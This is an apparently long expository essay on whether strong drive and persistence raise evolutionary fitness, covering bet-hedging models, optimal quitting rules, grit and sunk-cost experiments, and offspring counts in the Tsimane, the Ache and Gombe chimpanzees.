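Changing conditions can affect which level of drive is best. In bet-hedging, a lineage accepts a lower average number of offspring in exchange for less variation between generations. This can be an advantage because populations grow by multiplication. *The Origin of Behavior* (Brennan and Lo, 2011) compares a lineage that always has 3 offspring per member with one that has 4 in good generations and 2 in bad ones, which are equally likely. Both average 3, but one good and one bad generation together multiply the variable lineage by 8, while two generations multiply the steady one by 9. After 20 generations, half of them good, the variable lineage is 31% as large as the steady one.

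A changing environment gives a moderate type an advantage that a short study would miss. Suppose driven people have a fitness of 1.3 in half of all generations and 0.7 in the other half, while moderate people always have a fitness of 1. Both types have the same average fitness, but over the long run driven people lose about 5% per generation relative to moderate people. Dingemanse and colleagues found a possible example in great tits. The survival of intermediate explorers varied less from year to year than that of birds at the extremes.

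A lineage can also hedge by having members that behave differently. *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* (Brennan and Lo, 2012) illustrates this with animals that nest either in a valley or on a plateau. In sun, the valley provides shade and water, while nests on the plateau fail. In rain, the valley floods and only the plateau is safe.

### Deriving the best mixture

Suppose that conditions are sunny with probability p in each generation, and that every animal in the right place has m offspring and every animal in the wrong place has none. All members of a lineage inherit the same probability f of choosing the valley. In a large lineage, a share f therefore nests there. A sunny generation multiplies the lineage by mf and a rainy one by m(1 − f). After T generations, k of them sunny, each founder has

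(mf)^k × (m(1 − f))^(T − k)

descendants. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and dividing by T gives the average growth per generation. Over a long period k/T approaches p, so the average approaches

I(f) = log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

Here log is the natural logarithm, and the lineage multiplies by exp(I) in a typical generation. To find the best f, set the slope of I to zero:

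p/f − (1 − p)/(1 − f) = 0

Multiplying out gives p(1 − f) = (1 − p)f, so f = p. The curve bends downwards everywhere, so this is the maximum. The lineage grows fastest when the share of members in the valley equals the probability of sun, whatever the value of m. Psychologists call this probability matching.

Brennan and Lo use m = 3 and p = 0.6 as their example. The table shows the outcomes for different mixtures, including the size of a lineage that starts with 1,000 members after six sunny and four rainy generations.

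| Share choosing the valley | Arithmetic mean of offspring | Typical growth per generation | Size after ten generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.50 | 1.50 | 57,700 |
| 60% | 1.56 | 1.53 | 70,500 |
| 90% | 1.74 | 1.12 | 3,140 |
| 99% | 1.79 | 0.47 | Less than 1 |
| 100% | 1.80 | 0 | 0 |

The lineage that always chooses the valley has the highest arithmetic mean and dies out in the first rainy generation. A lineage in which 99% choose the valley shrinks by about half in a typical generation. The arithmetic mean is correct, but it depends on very unlikely histories. The chance of ten sunny generations in a row is 0.6%, and in that case each founder of the all-valley lineage has 59,049 descendants. In the other 99.4% of histories there are none, so the average is 357 per founder, which is 1.8 to the tenth power.

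Small departures from the best mixture do little harm. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), which applies the same model to AI agents, shows that the growth lost is roughly (f − p)²/(2p(1 − p)). Choosing the valley 50% of the time instead of 60% reduces growth by about 2%. The loss rises steeply near the extremes, and a lineage that chooses the valley more than about 93% of the time shrinks.

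### Shared and independent luck

The result depends on all members of the lineage facing the same weather. Suppose instead that each nest independently has a 60% chance that the valley is the right place for it. In a large lineage, about 60% of the valley nests succeed in every generation. The lineage always grows by a factor of 3 × (0.6f + 0.4(1 − f)), or 1.2 + 0.6f, which is highest when f = 1. The arithmetic means in the table become the actual growth rates. Always choosing the valley multiplies the lineage by 1.8 each generation, so 1,000 founders have about 357,000 descendants after ten generations, compared with about 85,000 for the 60/40 lineage.

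Most real risks lie between these two cases, since a lineage faces both dangers that affect a whole district, such as drought, and dangers that affect one person, such as snakebite. Suppose that half the nests depend on the general weather and half on their own luck. With the same numbers, the lineage does best with 92% of its nests in the valley. It then grows 1.63-fold, compared with 1.62-fold if it always chooses the valley, so mixing adds almost nothing. If fewer than about 46% of nests depend on the general weather, mixing does not help.

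Brennan and Lo point out that exact probability matching is a special case. It also depends on the wrong choice leaving no offspring. If nests in the wrong place still produced one offspring each, and all nests again shared the same luck, the best mixture would be 70/30. If they produced two, always choosing the valley would be best. Bet-hedging by variety is therefore favored only when failures are both widely shared and close to total.

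### What bet-hedging implies for single-mindedness

Committing everything to one option, as a single-minded person does, can be the best choice for each individual and still wipe out a lineage that shares the habit. For example, an animal with a 60% chance of raising young in the valley and a 40% chance on the plateau does best by always nesting in the valley. But if all its descendants inherit this habit and face the same weather, one rainy generation will kill the whole line.

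However, the danger is that relatives all make the same bet, not that each commits fully to one. If one sister devotes her life to herding, another to trade and a brother to fishing, a drought may ruin only one of them, even though all three are single-minded. In the model, a lineage grows equally fast whether 60% of its members nest only in the valley or every member raises 60% of its brood there. In practice, whether individuals should specialize or divide their effort depends on how results increase with effort. In the earlier model of status, health and child care, each extra hour spent on one need added less than the last, so dividing time was best. Specialists may do better where a skill takes decades to master.

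For bet-hedging to make drive rare, driven people would have to fail at the same time, whatever their goals. A famine might cause this if it mainly killed people who had neglected the relatives and neighbours who could have fed them. Families with a few easy-going members would then survive when families made up entirely of driven people did not. This is possible, but it would explain only why some members of a family lack drive, not why very driven people are as rare as one in 740. For matching to produce that share, there would have to be one generation in 740, or roughly one every 20,000 years, in which only extremely driven people left children.

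### Variety among relatives and flexibility within one person

*The evolution of personality disorders* (Gutiérrez and Valdesoiro, 2023) treats diversification among relatives and flexibility as separate ways in which personality differences can arise. Diversification means that one inherited tendency produces different individuals, while flexibility, which biologists call plasticity, means that one individual changes its behaviour when conditions change.

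Flexibility is far better when animals can predict conditions. With a perfect forecast, every member could nest in the right place, and the lineage would triple in every generation instead of growing 1.53-fold. Even a forecast that is right 80% of the time would raise growth to about 1.84-fold. But because all members would receive the same forecast, the lineage should still hedge, with about 86% nesting in the valley after a forecast of sun and 27% after a forecast of rain.

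Great tits seem bad at this kind of adjustment. Slow explorers survive better when many birds breed close together, but the Max Planck Society's *Competition favours shy tits* reports that individuals explored faster when density rose. People can drop a plan, change trades or move away when conditions worsen, so they have less need for relatives with different, fixed temperaments. Flexibility helps only if people notice the change in time and still have enough years left for something else.

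Bet-hedging explains differences between people with the same genes better than it explains the heritable differences found in most genetic research on personality. If valley-nesting parents had only valley-nesting young, a 60/40 population would really be two lineages, and each would die out in its first bad generation. The mixture survives only if parents of either kind produce offspring of both kinds. Identical twins do differ considerably in personality, with scores that correlate at only about 0.47. But questionnaire error and different experiences account for some of this, and no one appears to have shown that any of the remainder is an evolved hedge. Sexual reproduction also makes siblings genetically different, so families get some variety without any special adaptation for it.

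Laboratory experiments on probability matching may not provide better evidence. If a light is red 70% of the time and green otherwise, people often guess red on about 70% of trials. This makes them right 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), whereas always guessing red would make them right 70% of the time. Brennan and Lo attribute this behavior to selection under shared risk. But Feher da Silva and Baldo (2012), in *A Simple Artificial Life Model Explains Irrational Behavior in Human Decision-Making*, note that many other species stick with the better option, even though they also face shared risks such as droughts and hard winters. People may match probabilities because they are looking for a pattern that isn't there. *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* cites experiments in which people who matched probabilities in random sequences were more accurate when there was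 a real pattern to find.

There is almost no direct human evidence for personality. Gutiérrez and Valdesoiro think that fluctuating selection may operate in people but acknowledge that the data are limited. One of their few human examples is that some personality traits affect fertility differently in Tsimane women near towns than in those in the forest, but this is a difference between places, not generations. Their support for bet-hedging comes from findings across species, not from records of human families. A real test would have to follow many lineages, including those that died out, through good and bad generations to see whether families with more varied levels of drive lasted longer. Genealogies compiled from living descendants would not be enough, because they leave out the families that died out.

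## The cost of not giving up

People who can drop a failing plan still need a way to tell when to drop it. Biologists worked out the basic answer for foraging animals. A bird picking insects from a bush finds many at first, then fewer. While it hunts for the last ones, it misses the food it could find in a fresh bush. That missed food is the opportunity cost of staying, or the value of the best alternative the bird gives up.

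### When leaving is the best choice

The biologist Eric Charnov published the standard rule, the marginal value theorem, in 1976. An animal does best to leave a patch of food when its current rate of gain has fallen to the average rate for the whole habitat, including travel time. *How optimal foragers should respond to habitat changes* gives the condition as

F′(t) = F(t)/(T + t)

Here F(t) is the food gained in a patch after time t, and T is the travel time between patches. The left side is the rate of gain at the moment of leaving. The right side is the average rate over a full cycle of travelling and feeding.

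Suppose F(t) = √t, so a bird has to stay four times as long to find twice as much food, and the flight to the next bush takes 4 minutes. The rate at which the bird is finding food when it leaves is then 1/(2√t), and the condition reduces to 4 + t = 2t, so the best stay is 4 minutes.

| Stay (minutes) | Food per bush | Food per minute, with travel | Loss compared with the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.200 | 20% |
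| 4 | 2 | 0.250 | None |
| 16 | 4 | 0.200 | 20% |
| 64 | 8 | 0.118 | 53% |

A bird that stays 16 minutes at each bush gets twice as much food from it as a bird that stays 4 minutes, but eats 20% less over the day. Someone watching a single bush would think the more persistent bird was doing better. Leaving too early is just as harmful, since a stay four times too short reduces the day's food by the same amount as one four times too long.

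With this gain curve, the bird should always stay as long as it takes to travel to the next bush, so if that bush were 16 minutes away, it should stay 16 minutes. People who would have to retrain or move house to change course should therefore persist longer than people who can switch easily. Animals follow the rule only roughly. In *Reward maximization assessed using a sequential patch depletion task*, rats stayed longer when switching took longer, as the theorem predicts, but they stayed too long when switching was quick and left too early when it was slow. They may use simpler rules. *Continuous foraging behavior shapes patch-leaving decisions in pigeons* (Hidalgo-Gadea, Güntürkün and colleagues, 2026) lists several that biologists have proposed, such as leaving after a fixed time, a fixed number of items or a spell without food.

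The marginal value theorem assumes that patches become depleted and, as *Grocery Shopping Under Simplified Marginal Value Theorem Predictions* points out, that the forager knows how profitable they are. Many large goals bring almost no reward until the end, and nobody knows beforehand whether they are achievable. The reason to quit such a goal is that failure is evidence it may be unachievable.

Suppose a mathematician thinks there is a 50% chance that a problem is within her reach. If it is, she will solve it at a rate of 10% a year, and the solution is worth 40 years of ordinary work to her. The first year on the problem is worth about 0.5 × 0.1 × 40 = 2 ordinary years, so she should start. But every year without a solution makes it more likely that the problem is beyond her. After t such years, the chance that it is within reach is

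p(t) = e^(−0.1t)/(1 + e^(−0.1t))

This falls to 25% after 11 years. Another year is then worth 0.25 × 0.1 × 40 = 1 ordinary year, so from then on she would do better to work on something else, even though she values the solution as much as ever and is no more tired or impatient.

### Finding out what else there is

Both calculations require some idea of what the alternatives are worth. People learn this by exploring, which means trying options of uncertain value instead of exploiting the best one they know.

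Suppose a young man can fish, which he knows will bring him 5 units of food a year, or try herding. Herding has a one-in-four chance of suiting him and bringing 10 a year, and otherwise it would bring 1. It averages 3.25, so fishing looks better. But if he tries herding for a year, he can then keep the better of the two. With 20 years ahead of him, the trial gives him an average total of 122, compared with 100 if he fishes throughout. If he commits to fishing at the start, he has a one-in-four chance of spending his life in the worse occupation without ever finding out, because fishing will keep bringing what he expected.

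The trial is worthwhile only if he has at least three years left. Commitment therefore makes more sense late in life than early. A short trial can also mislead. If one trade succeeds in 70% of seasons and another in 50%, someone who tries each once and commits to whichever went better (tossing a coin after a tie) will choose the worse one 40% of the time. Someone who tries each for ten seasons will still choose the worse one 18% of the time. AI agents can also settle too early on one approach during training.

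### One goal, one point of failure

Even a well-chosen goal can fail because of an injury, a rival or a change of ruler. Suppose there is a 30% chance of this for any goal. Someone with a single goal then has a 30% chance of ending up with nothing. Someone with four goals that fail independently has a chance of only 0.8%. (The danger here is to one person's life, not to a lineage whose members all take the same risk.)

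On average, both people achieve 70% of what they set out to do, so the single goal is worse only if the first successes matter more than later ones. If well-being rises with the square root of the share achieved, as in the earlier model of status and health, average well-being is 0.70 with the single goal and 0.82 with the four goals. But dividing effort may also make each goal harder to reach, and if it lowered the chance of success for each from 70% to less than about 54%, the single goal would be better. A surgeon who trained for a quarter of the usual time would have a lower chance than that, but a gardener with four crops might not.

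### How long the wait will be

The psychologists Joseph McGuire and Joseph Kable argued in 2013 that giving up on a distant reward, which is often blamed on weak self-control, can be the best response to uncertainty about the delay. If a bus is equally likely to come at any moment in the next 20 minutes, a passenger who has waited 10 minutes can expect to wait 5 more, and so has more reason to stay than at the start. But suppose that most waits are short and a few are extremely long, so that the chance of waiting more than t minutes is 1/(1 + t)². Someone who has waited 10 minutes is then probably in one of the long waits and can expect another 11. In that case it is reasonable to wait for a while and then leave, even if the passenger has learned nothing except that the bus has not yet come.

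McGuire and Kable asked people to predict such delays. In several everyday situations, people predicted a longer remaining wait when more time had already passed. McGuire and Kable applied the same idea to the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one treat now or wait for two. The child does not know how long the adult will be away.

A child may also doubt that the second treat will come at all. In *Varieties of trust in preschoolers' learning and practical decisions*, children in one condition waited an average of 734 seconds out of a possible 900. In two other conditions, where commitments had first fallen through, they waited 535 and 394 seconds. *Delaying gratification depends on social trust* reports that people judging only from descriptions and faces were less willing to wait for a reward from someone who seemed untrustworthy. Some apparent differences in persistence may therefore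 be differences in what people expect. A person who grew up where patient work was usually rewarded has better reason to spend ten years on a project than someone whose savings or land other people kept taking.

### Effort as a measure of what one is missing

Also in 2013, the psychologist Robert Kurzban and colleagues proposed that the mind tracks opportunity costs and that people experience the result as effort. On this account, a hard task feels unpleasant because it occupies mental capacities that could be doing something else, not because it uses up a mental resource. *Feeling the force* gives the example of daydreaming, which is immediately rewarding and always available. A demanding task leaves less capacity for daydreaming than an easy one, so its opportunity cost is higher. If the reward for a task is fixed, continuing becomes less worthwhile over time, and the person should feel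 more tired and put in less effort.

If this is right, people who work on one thing for decades may not need extraordinary willpower, because other activities tempt them less and the work therefore feels less effortful to them than it would to others.

The account remains disputed. *An Integrative Model of Effortful Control* lists two rival explanations, that effortful tasks use up energy such as glucose and that the brain can run only a few demanding processes at once. It adds a third, that the brain's units for effortful work weaken with use. *When do we experience effort?* rejects all theories in which effort signals a cost. These disagreements are about what effort feels like and why, and the opportunity costs exist whether or not anyone feels them.

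### Gritty people in losing positions

The psychologist Angela Duckworth popularized the term "grit" for sustained effort towards long-term goals. Most research on grit has looked for benefits. The Association for Psychological Science's *True Grit*, for example, describes a study in which grittier children did better in spelling bees because they spent more time on the hardest and least pleasant kind of practice. Gale Lucas and colleagues looked for harm instead in three experiments published in 2015.

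In the first experiment, 426 undergraduates had 20 minutes to solve anagrams, and each correct answer gave them another chance to win $100, according to USC's *If the going gets tough, when should the tough give up?* (2015). Government Executive's *'Grit' Isn't That Great, Research Shows* (2015) reports that the set included 16 anagrams with no solution and 21 very difficult ones. The best strategy was to skip these. Students who had agreed more strongly with statements such as "I finish whatever I begin" attempted fewer anagrams because they got stuck on the hard ones. In the second experiment, a rigged computer game, grittier players tried harder when they were losing but not when they were winning.

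In the third experiment, participants who were falling behind in a mathematics game could stop and take $1, or continue and receive $2 if they won and nothing if they lost. Continuing paid more on average only for someone with a better than even chance of winning. Grittier people were more likely to continue when they were losing, though they solved no more problems than others. They also felt more optimistic, so they may have weighed the offer sensibly but overestimated their chances. Some may have cared more about winning than about a dollar.

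Alaoui and Fons-Rosen (2021), in *Know when to fold'em*, avoided this difficulty by comparing what people did with what they had planned. They used a simplified roulette game, where neither skill nor optimism about one's skill matters. According to their 2017 presentation of the experiment, they asked 138 people beforehand how far they would let a stake of 2,000 tokens (€20) fall before they stopped. At least 30% then played on past their limit. The correlation between grit and this overplaying was 0.29.

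Alaoui and Fons-Rosen split the grit questions into tenacity (not letting setbacks discourage one, finishing what one begins) and diligence (working hard). Tenacity correlated with overplaying at 0.33, and diligence made no difference once they controlled for tenacity. In a separate online survey of nearly 4,000 people, more diligent people had more education, while tenacity had no clear link with education after adjusting for country and background. In American schools, however, both traits were associated with higher test scores. Persistence as defined at the outset is closer to tenacity than to diligence, so some of the success people credit to persistence may come from hard work.

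A correlation of 0.33 accounts for about 11% of the differences in overplaying, and other studies have found no such effect or the opposite. *Grit Is Not Correlated with Time Spent Working on Anagram Problems* (Miller, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) reports no correlation among 397 students. In Jannati's *Grit, Loss Aversion, and Investor Behavior*, some participants did a writing task about grit before trading in an artificial stock market. The task reduced their tendency to hold on to losing shares and sell winning ones by 15% to 24%, mostly because they were readier to sell the losers. A short writing task is not the same as a lasting trait, and persisting with a strategy can require giving up a particular investment. Even so, the experiments support only the modest claim that tenacious people sometimes keep going when it is against their interests. The experiments lasted minutes and involved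 a few dollars, so they are a weak guide to careers.

### Sunk costs in mice, rats and people

A sunk cost is time, money or effort that nobody can recover. It should not affect a decision, because it is the same whatever one decides, but people often take it into account anyway. *Capuchin and rhesus monkeys show sunk cost effects in a psychomotor task* gives the example of the Concorde airliner, which governments kept paying for after it was clear that it would fail commercially.

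In 2018, Brian Sweis and colleagues compared mice, rats and humans (summarized in Bownds 2018, *When persistence doesn't pay*). The mice and rats had a limited time to collect food from four sites with different flavours. At each site, a signal told the animal how long it would have to wait, and it could accept or move on. If it accepted, it could still leave during the wait. In the human version, described in *Sensitivity to Sunk Costs Depends on Attention to the Delay*, people had 30 minutes to collect video clips from four categories, and a download bar showed the wait for each 4-second clip.

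If two waits each have 10 seconds left, the decision to stay or quit should be the same, even if one began 20 seconds ago and the other just now. But mice, rats and humans were all more likely to stay if they had already waited longer. Time spent deciding whether to accept the wait had no such effect. Medical Xpress' *Study suggests mice and rats, like humans, make poor choices* (2018) reports that the rodents kept waiting even when they knew a better treat was available.

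Critics have argued for a simpler explanation. Suppose half of the animals that start a wait are keen on the food and have a 5% chance of leaving in each interval, while the other half are lukewarm and have a 50% chance. In the first interval, 27.5% of the animals leave. After three intervals, most of the lukewarm ones have gone, and only about 11% of the remaining animals leave in the next. Those that remain seem to have become more committed, though none has changed. The researchers who developed the tasks replied that such a model does not reproduce the results of several other versions of the tasks. Their later paper, *Sunk cost sensitivity during change-of-mind decisions*, found the effect mainly when the animal or person should not have accepted the wait.

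Other methods give similar results. In *Parametric shift from rational to irrational decisions in mice*, mice kept pressing a lever for rewards that required an unreasonable number of presses. Questionnaires about imaginary investments are weaker evidence because *On the Low Reliability of Sunk Cost Vignettes* questions whether different scenarios measure the same thing.

If such distant relatives share the bias, it either does little harm or usually helps. In nature, an animal that has already waited or dug for a long time is often closer to the food, so time spent is a fair guide to time remaining. The tasks show the remaining wait, so time spent is no longer a useful guide. People seem inclined to stay too long once they have committed to something, which complicates any simple claim that evolution made them quick to quit. Lifelong single-mindedness may therefore be rare more because people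 seldom make such commitments, or because better alternatives turn up over the years, than because people give up easily.

### Brain mechanisms for stopping

If quitting at the right time improves fitness, brains should have evolved ways to do it. Zebrafish larvae are the clearest example. A larva swims to keep its place when the scene beneath it drifts forward. Researchers hold the larva in a gel with its tail free and project moving stripes under it. Each flick of the tail normally shifts the stripes as if the fish had moved, but the researchers can disconnect the tail from the display so that swimming no longer affects the stripes. The fish tries vigorously for a while, then stops.

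In 2019, Yu Mu and colleagues traced giving up in fish to two kinds of cell. Neurons that release norepinephrine, a chemical messenger linked to arousal, fire when swimming fails. Radial astroglia, a type of support cell, respond to these signals, and their activity builds as failures accumulate. They then suppress swimming. When the researchers prevented the astroglia from responding, the fish persisted longer. *Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling* (2025) repeated the experiment and found that the astroglia act through purines, a family of molecules that includes ATP, the cell's fuel.

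Quitting involves other circuits too. When slightly older zebrafish larvae receive electric shocks they can't escape, they try vigorously to get away at first, then stop moving. *Larval Zebrafish as a Model for Mechanistic Discovery in Mental Health* reports that the ventral habenula, a small region deep in the brain, is unusually active during this switch. Kyle Parker and colleagues found in 2019 that certain neurons in mice became active as the animals gave up working for sugar. When the researchers inhibited these neurons, the mice kept trying longer.

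These animals stopped because their brains detected failure and ended the behaviour, not simply because their muscles were exhausted. Blocking the mechanism made them persist. But a fish that stops swimming soon tries again, and nobody has shown that the same cells play any part in a person's decision to leave a career.

### Low mood and letting go

The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse proposed that low mood serves a similar function in people over weeks or months. In his 2000 article *Is Depression an Adaptation?*, he argued that pessimism and lack of energy can stop a person from wasting effort or taking risks in pursuit of an unreachable goal. If the person cannot give up the goal, low mood may deepen into depression. He distinguished ordinary low mood, which could be useful, from severe depression, which often is not.

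In 2009, Carsten Wrosch and Gregory Miller reported a study of 97 adolescent girls. Girls who started with more depressive symptoms became better at giving up unattainable goals over the following year, and the girls whose ability to do this improved most had fewer symptoms later. Nesse's hypothesis predicts this sequence, but the sample was small.

Critics doubt both the mechanism and the evidence. Daniel Nettle argued in 2004 that depression is not an adaptation. In his view, emotional sensitivity varies in the population, and people at the extreme are vulnerable to depression but gain nothing from it. Paul Andrews and Anderson Thomson proposed in 2009 that depression keeps people's attention on a difficult problem until they solve it, which is nearly the reverse of Nesse's idea. Depressed people do often brood on the goal they have lost.

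A large meta-analysis also gives the hypothesis little support. *A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes* (Riddell et al., 2025) combined 1,421 results from 235 studies of how people adjust their goals when they run into difficulties. Unpleasant feelings were not reliably associated with giving up a goal (correlation −0.10, 95% interval −0.29 to 0.09). Giving up was more clearly related to evidence about the goal itself, such as negative feedback about whether it was suitable (0.45, from only three samples) and an "action crisis", in which people are torn between going on and quitting (0.36). However, many of the studies asked people how easily they generally let go of goals, which can't show whether a particular spell of low mood ended a particular pursuit.

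### What happens to people who let go

In 2020, Meaghan Barlow and colleagues combined 31 samples and found that people who could give up unattainable goals had a slightly better quality of life (a correlation of 0.08). The ability to take up new goals was more strongly linked to quality of life (0.19). Being able to give up goals was associated with fewer depressive symptoms in most samples, but with more among people already at risk of depression.

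Riddell and colleagues found much the same with more data.

| | Well-being | Distress | Progress towards goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letting go of a goal | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.12 | −0.13 |
| Taking up a new goal | 0.26 | −0.21 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| General flexibility about goals | 0.33 | −0.27 | 0.16 |

Giving up a goal, by itself, relieves some distress but adds little to well-being. We would expect this from the marginal value theorem, because leaving a patch helps a forager only if there is another to go to. More flexible people tended to be slightly more persistent (a correlation of 0.09), though this result comes from only three samples.

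Riddell and colleagues rate the overall evidence as low to moderate. Only about 36% of the studies were experiments or followed people over time, and people who are already content may find it easier to start again. None of these outcomes is a measure of evolutionary fitness. Riddell said in Curtin University's announcement of the work that the next step is to find out exactly when people should stick with a goal or change course.

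### Achievements that came after the sensible time to quit

Andrew Wiles worked for seven years, mostly in secret, on Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than three centuries. He announced a proof in 1993, learned that it had a serious gap, and spent another year repairing it. By the end of that year he was close to giving up. Many great achievements have a similar history, and some argue that they would not exist if the people responsible had followed the rules for rational quitting.

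The philosophers Paul and Morton (2016) offer a version of this defence for people who still value a goal but have become discouraged about reaching it. People pursuing difficult goals almost always meet discouraging evidence, so someone who revised their expectations at every setback would never finish. Paul and Morton therefore defend a degree of "epistemic resilience", which means being slow to change one's mind in response to such evidence.

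People may also misjudge what more effort would bring. Brian Lucas and Loran Nordgren's *People Underestimate the Value of Persistence for Creative Performance* (2015) reports seven studies in which people who kept working on creative tasks consistently produced more than they had predicted. Creative thinking feels difficult, and they took the difficulty as a sign that they were running out of ideas. The studies did not select for successful people, so they are good evidence that people can quit too early. But the tasks were short, and there were more ideas to find.

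The histories of great achievements are much weaker evidence because of survivorship bias. People rarely write biographies of those who persisted and failed. The mathematician's problem shows how misleading this can be. Suppose 1,000 mathematicians each face such a problem and work on it for up to 30 years instead of quitting after 11, the rational time to stop. About 475 eventually succeed, 142 of them after year 11. Those 142 account for 30% of the solutions, and each could truthfully say that quitting would have been a mistake. But 667 people were still working at year 11, and 525 of them never succeeded. Together, the 667 worked about 10,900 extra years for solutions worth about 5,700 years of ordinary work.

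A fair test of persistence has to follow everyone who started. The economist Thomas Åstebro tracked 1,091 inventions submitted to a Canadian evaluation service. Only 75 reached the market. Six of these earned returns above 1,400%, but most of the 75 lost money. According to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), nearly half of the inventors whose projects the service graded as clearly hopeless carried on, and on average they doubled their losses before they stopped. Of 411 projects with the lowest grade, five reached the market and none succeeded.

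These inventors had an expert verdict, but someone working on a new problem may have no one to ask. Society can also gain from persistence that harms the person who persists, since everyone can use a proof or an invention. But a tendency to work on past year 11 would spread only if the 142 late successes led to enough extra children to make up for those the other 525 had missed out on having.

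## Offspring counts and breeding experiments

Researchers can look for the effect of drive on fitness by counting children. If drive lowered fitness, driven people should have fewer children than their neighbours. Communities without contraception are the most informative, because family size there depends mainly on health, marriage and food. Breeders can also let only the most active animals reproduce and measure how much the population's average activity level changes.

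### Industrious men among the Tsimane

Gurven and colleagues read a 43-item personality questionnaire aloud to 632 Tsimane adults and compared their answers with their family histories. Tsimane women have about nine births each, according to UC Santa Barbara's *Studying the Evolutionary Benefit of Personality Traits*. The scale closest to drive is industriousness, which combines items like persevering, thorough, efficient and energetic. Gurven had earlier found that Tsimane who described themselves as persevering tended to choose the other three as well.

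Among 215 men, each extra standard deviation of industriousness went with 0.74 more surviving children, after adjustment for age, schooling, Spanish fluency and region. The standardized slope, which works roughly like a correlation, was 0.18. It was 0.25 for extraversion and conscientiousness. No trait reliably predicted the share of a man's children who died before age 15. More industrious men started their families later, by about ten months per standard deviation. In a population that grows by almost 4% a year, children born ten months later count for about 3% less. That loss is small compared with the gain from 0.74 extra children, which would be 12% for men who averaged six.

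Among women, none of the traits predicted family size, child survival or age at first birth when the researchers combined all regions.

These figures are close to the example at the start of the inquiry, in which parents exceeded the population's average drive by 0.1 standard deviations. With an average of six surviving children, the gap is about 0.12 standard deviations for men and 0.04 for women, though the figure for women is statistically indistinguishable from zero. With a heritability of 0.4, the average gap of 0.08 would raise industriousness by one standard deviation in about 30 generations.

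Selection can't have favored industriousness like this for most of human history, or people would be unrecognizably industrious by now. The advantage may be recent, since the Tsimane population is growing unusually fast. Having children may also make men more industrious. The men answered the questionnaire after many of their children were born, and a father with eight children to feed has good reason to work hard. Healthy men may both work harder and have more children, which would hide any harm that hard work does. Gurven made a similar point about outgoing men, who were, if anything, healthier than others.

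The measurements are also noisy. When 34 people answered the questionnaire again a year later, their two industriousness scores correlated at 0.36. If the scores measure lasting character that poorly, the true link with surviving children could be closer to 0.3 than to the observed 0.18.

### Whether more is always better

The paper reports that one trait, industriousness in men, had its highest fitness at an intermediate level, although UC Santa Barbara's announcement of the study stated that no trait did. The fitted curve for surviving children peaks about one standard deviation above the average for all adults, or two thirds of a standard deviation above the average man. A man at the peak would have only about 0.14 more surviving children than the average man, while a man three standard deviations above the adult average would have about one fewer than the average man.

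Stabilizing selection on persistence would produce such a curve, but the evidence for it is weak. Chance alone would produce a bend this large about 9% of the time. The researchers also fitted a parabola, which would show a peak followed by a decline even if extra industriousness merely stopped helping beyond a certain level. Very few men were industrious enough to show whether the curve falls or levels off.

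The results for Tsimane women varied by region. Near the market town, more industrious women tended to have more children. In the villages downriver, the slope of this relationship was lower by about 1.3 births per standard deviation of industriousness. If the difference is real, no single level of industriousness is best for Tsimane women everywhere. But it could be due to chance. The researchers tested seven traits against four measures of reproduction in each sex, and six of those 56 comparisons showed a regional difference. Chance alone would produce at least three.

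### Outspoken men among the Ache

The Ache of eastern Paraguay hunted and gathered full time until the 1970s. In *Heritability and Fitness Correlates of Personality in the Ache*, Bailey, Walker and colleagues (2013) compared Ache people's personalities with how many children they had for their age. Self-ratings worked badly, so one anthropologist with more than 30 years of experience in Ache communities rated 66 men.

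Men whom he rated one standard deviation more extraverted had 0.57 more children, a standardized slope of about 0.23. The p-value was 0.07, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Bailey and colleagues point out that the result would pass a one-sided test, which they consider fair because an earlier study in rural Senegal had found more children among extraverted men. But none of their 12 tests of personality against reproduction reached the threshold when two-sided.

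The extraversion score rested on two items about whether a man tends to be quiet and whether he is assertive. Assertiveness is part of ambition, so the result weakly supports the idea that ambitious men had more children. But the anthropologist knew these men's families, and Bailey and colleagues warn that he may have unconsciously thought of fathers of many children as more outgoing.

Persistence showed no such advantage. The researchers measured conscientiousness with a single item about making plans and following them carefully, and it had no linear relation to the number of children. People at both extremes had slightly fewer children than those in the middle (p = 0.06).

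Recent history complicates the evidence from the Ache. After they made peaceful contact with outsiders in the 1970s, epidemics killed about 40% of them. Young men who quickly learned Spanish and Paraguayan customs gained status, and some gained the wives of older men. The traits that helped men in those years may have been useless to earlier generations.

### Dominant males at Gombe

Studies of chimpanzees avoid some of these problems, because researchers can follow the animals from birth to death and establish paternity from DNA. In *Personality traits, rank attainment, and siring success*, Weiss, Feldblum and colleagues (2023) used 37 years of records on 34 males in Gombe National Park, Tanzania. Field researchers had supplied personality ratings for 28 of these males in 2010. The paternity analysis covered 22 males and 55 infants.

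Rated Dominance is a personality trait distinct from rank. Chimpanzees with high scores strike observers as decisive, independent, fearless and persistent, but also as bullying, stingy and manipulative. Males with high scores rose higher in rank and sired more infants than their rank alone would predict. Near the average, one extra standard deviation of Dominance multiplied a male's odds of siring a given infant by 2.59 (95% confidence interval 1.30 to 5.16).

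Weiss and colleagues tested the model in which some animals invest in later reproduction and so become cautious. If that model explained personality in chimpanzees, bold males should do best at one stage of life and timid males at another. They found instead that dominant males had the advantage at all ages, which fits the objection by McElreath and colleagues that the model should fail in long-lived animals.

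Less conscientious males also tended to rank higher. Weiss and colleagues say that these males sired more offspring too, but the evidence is weak. Adding Conscientiousness to the statistical model did not improve its predictions of who sired which infant. Dominance and Conscientiousness also correlated at −0.60, so their effects are hard to separate with 22 males. In chimpanzees, Conscientiousness means being predictable and unaggressive as well as focused, so a low score doesn't mean that a male gives up easily.

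Another difficulty is that the observers who rated these males had known them for 16 years on average and had seen which of them rose. They may have judged a male to be persistent because he had succeeded.

Even among these chimpanzees, males with fairly high dominance did better than the most dominant ones. The fitted curve peaks at about 1.4 standard deviations above average dominance, and a male three standard deviations above average would do no better than an average one.

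| Group | Trait | Linear relation to offspring | Chance of a bend this large if there were none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsimane men | Industriousness | Positive | 9% |
| Ache men and women | Conscientiousness | None | 6% |
| Gombe males | Dominance | Positive | 5% |

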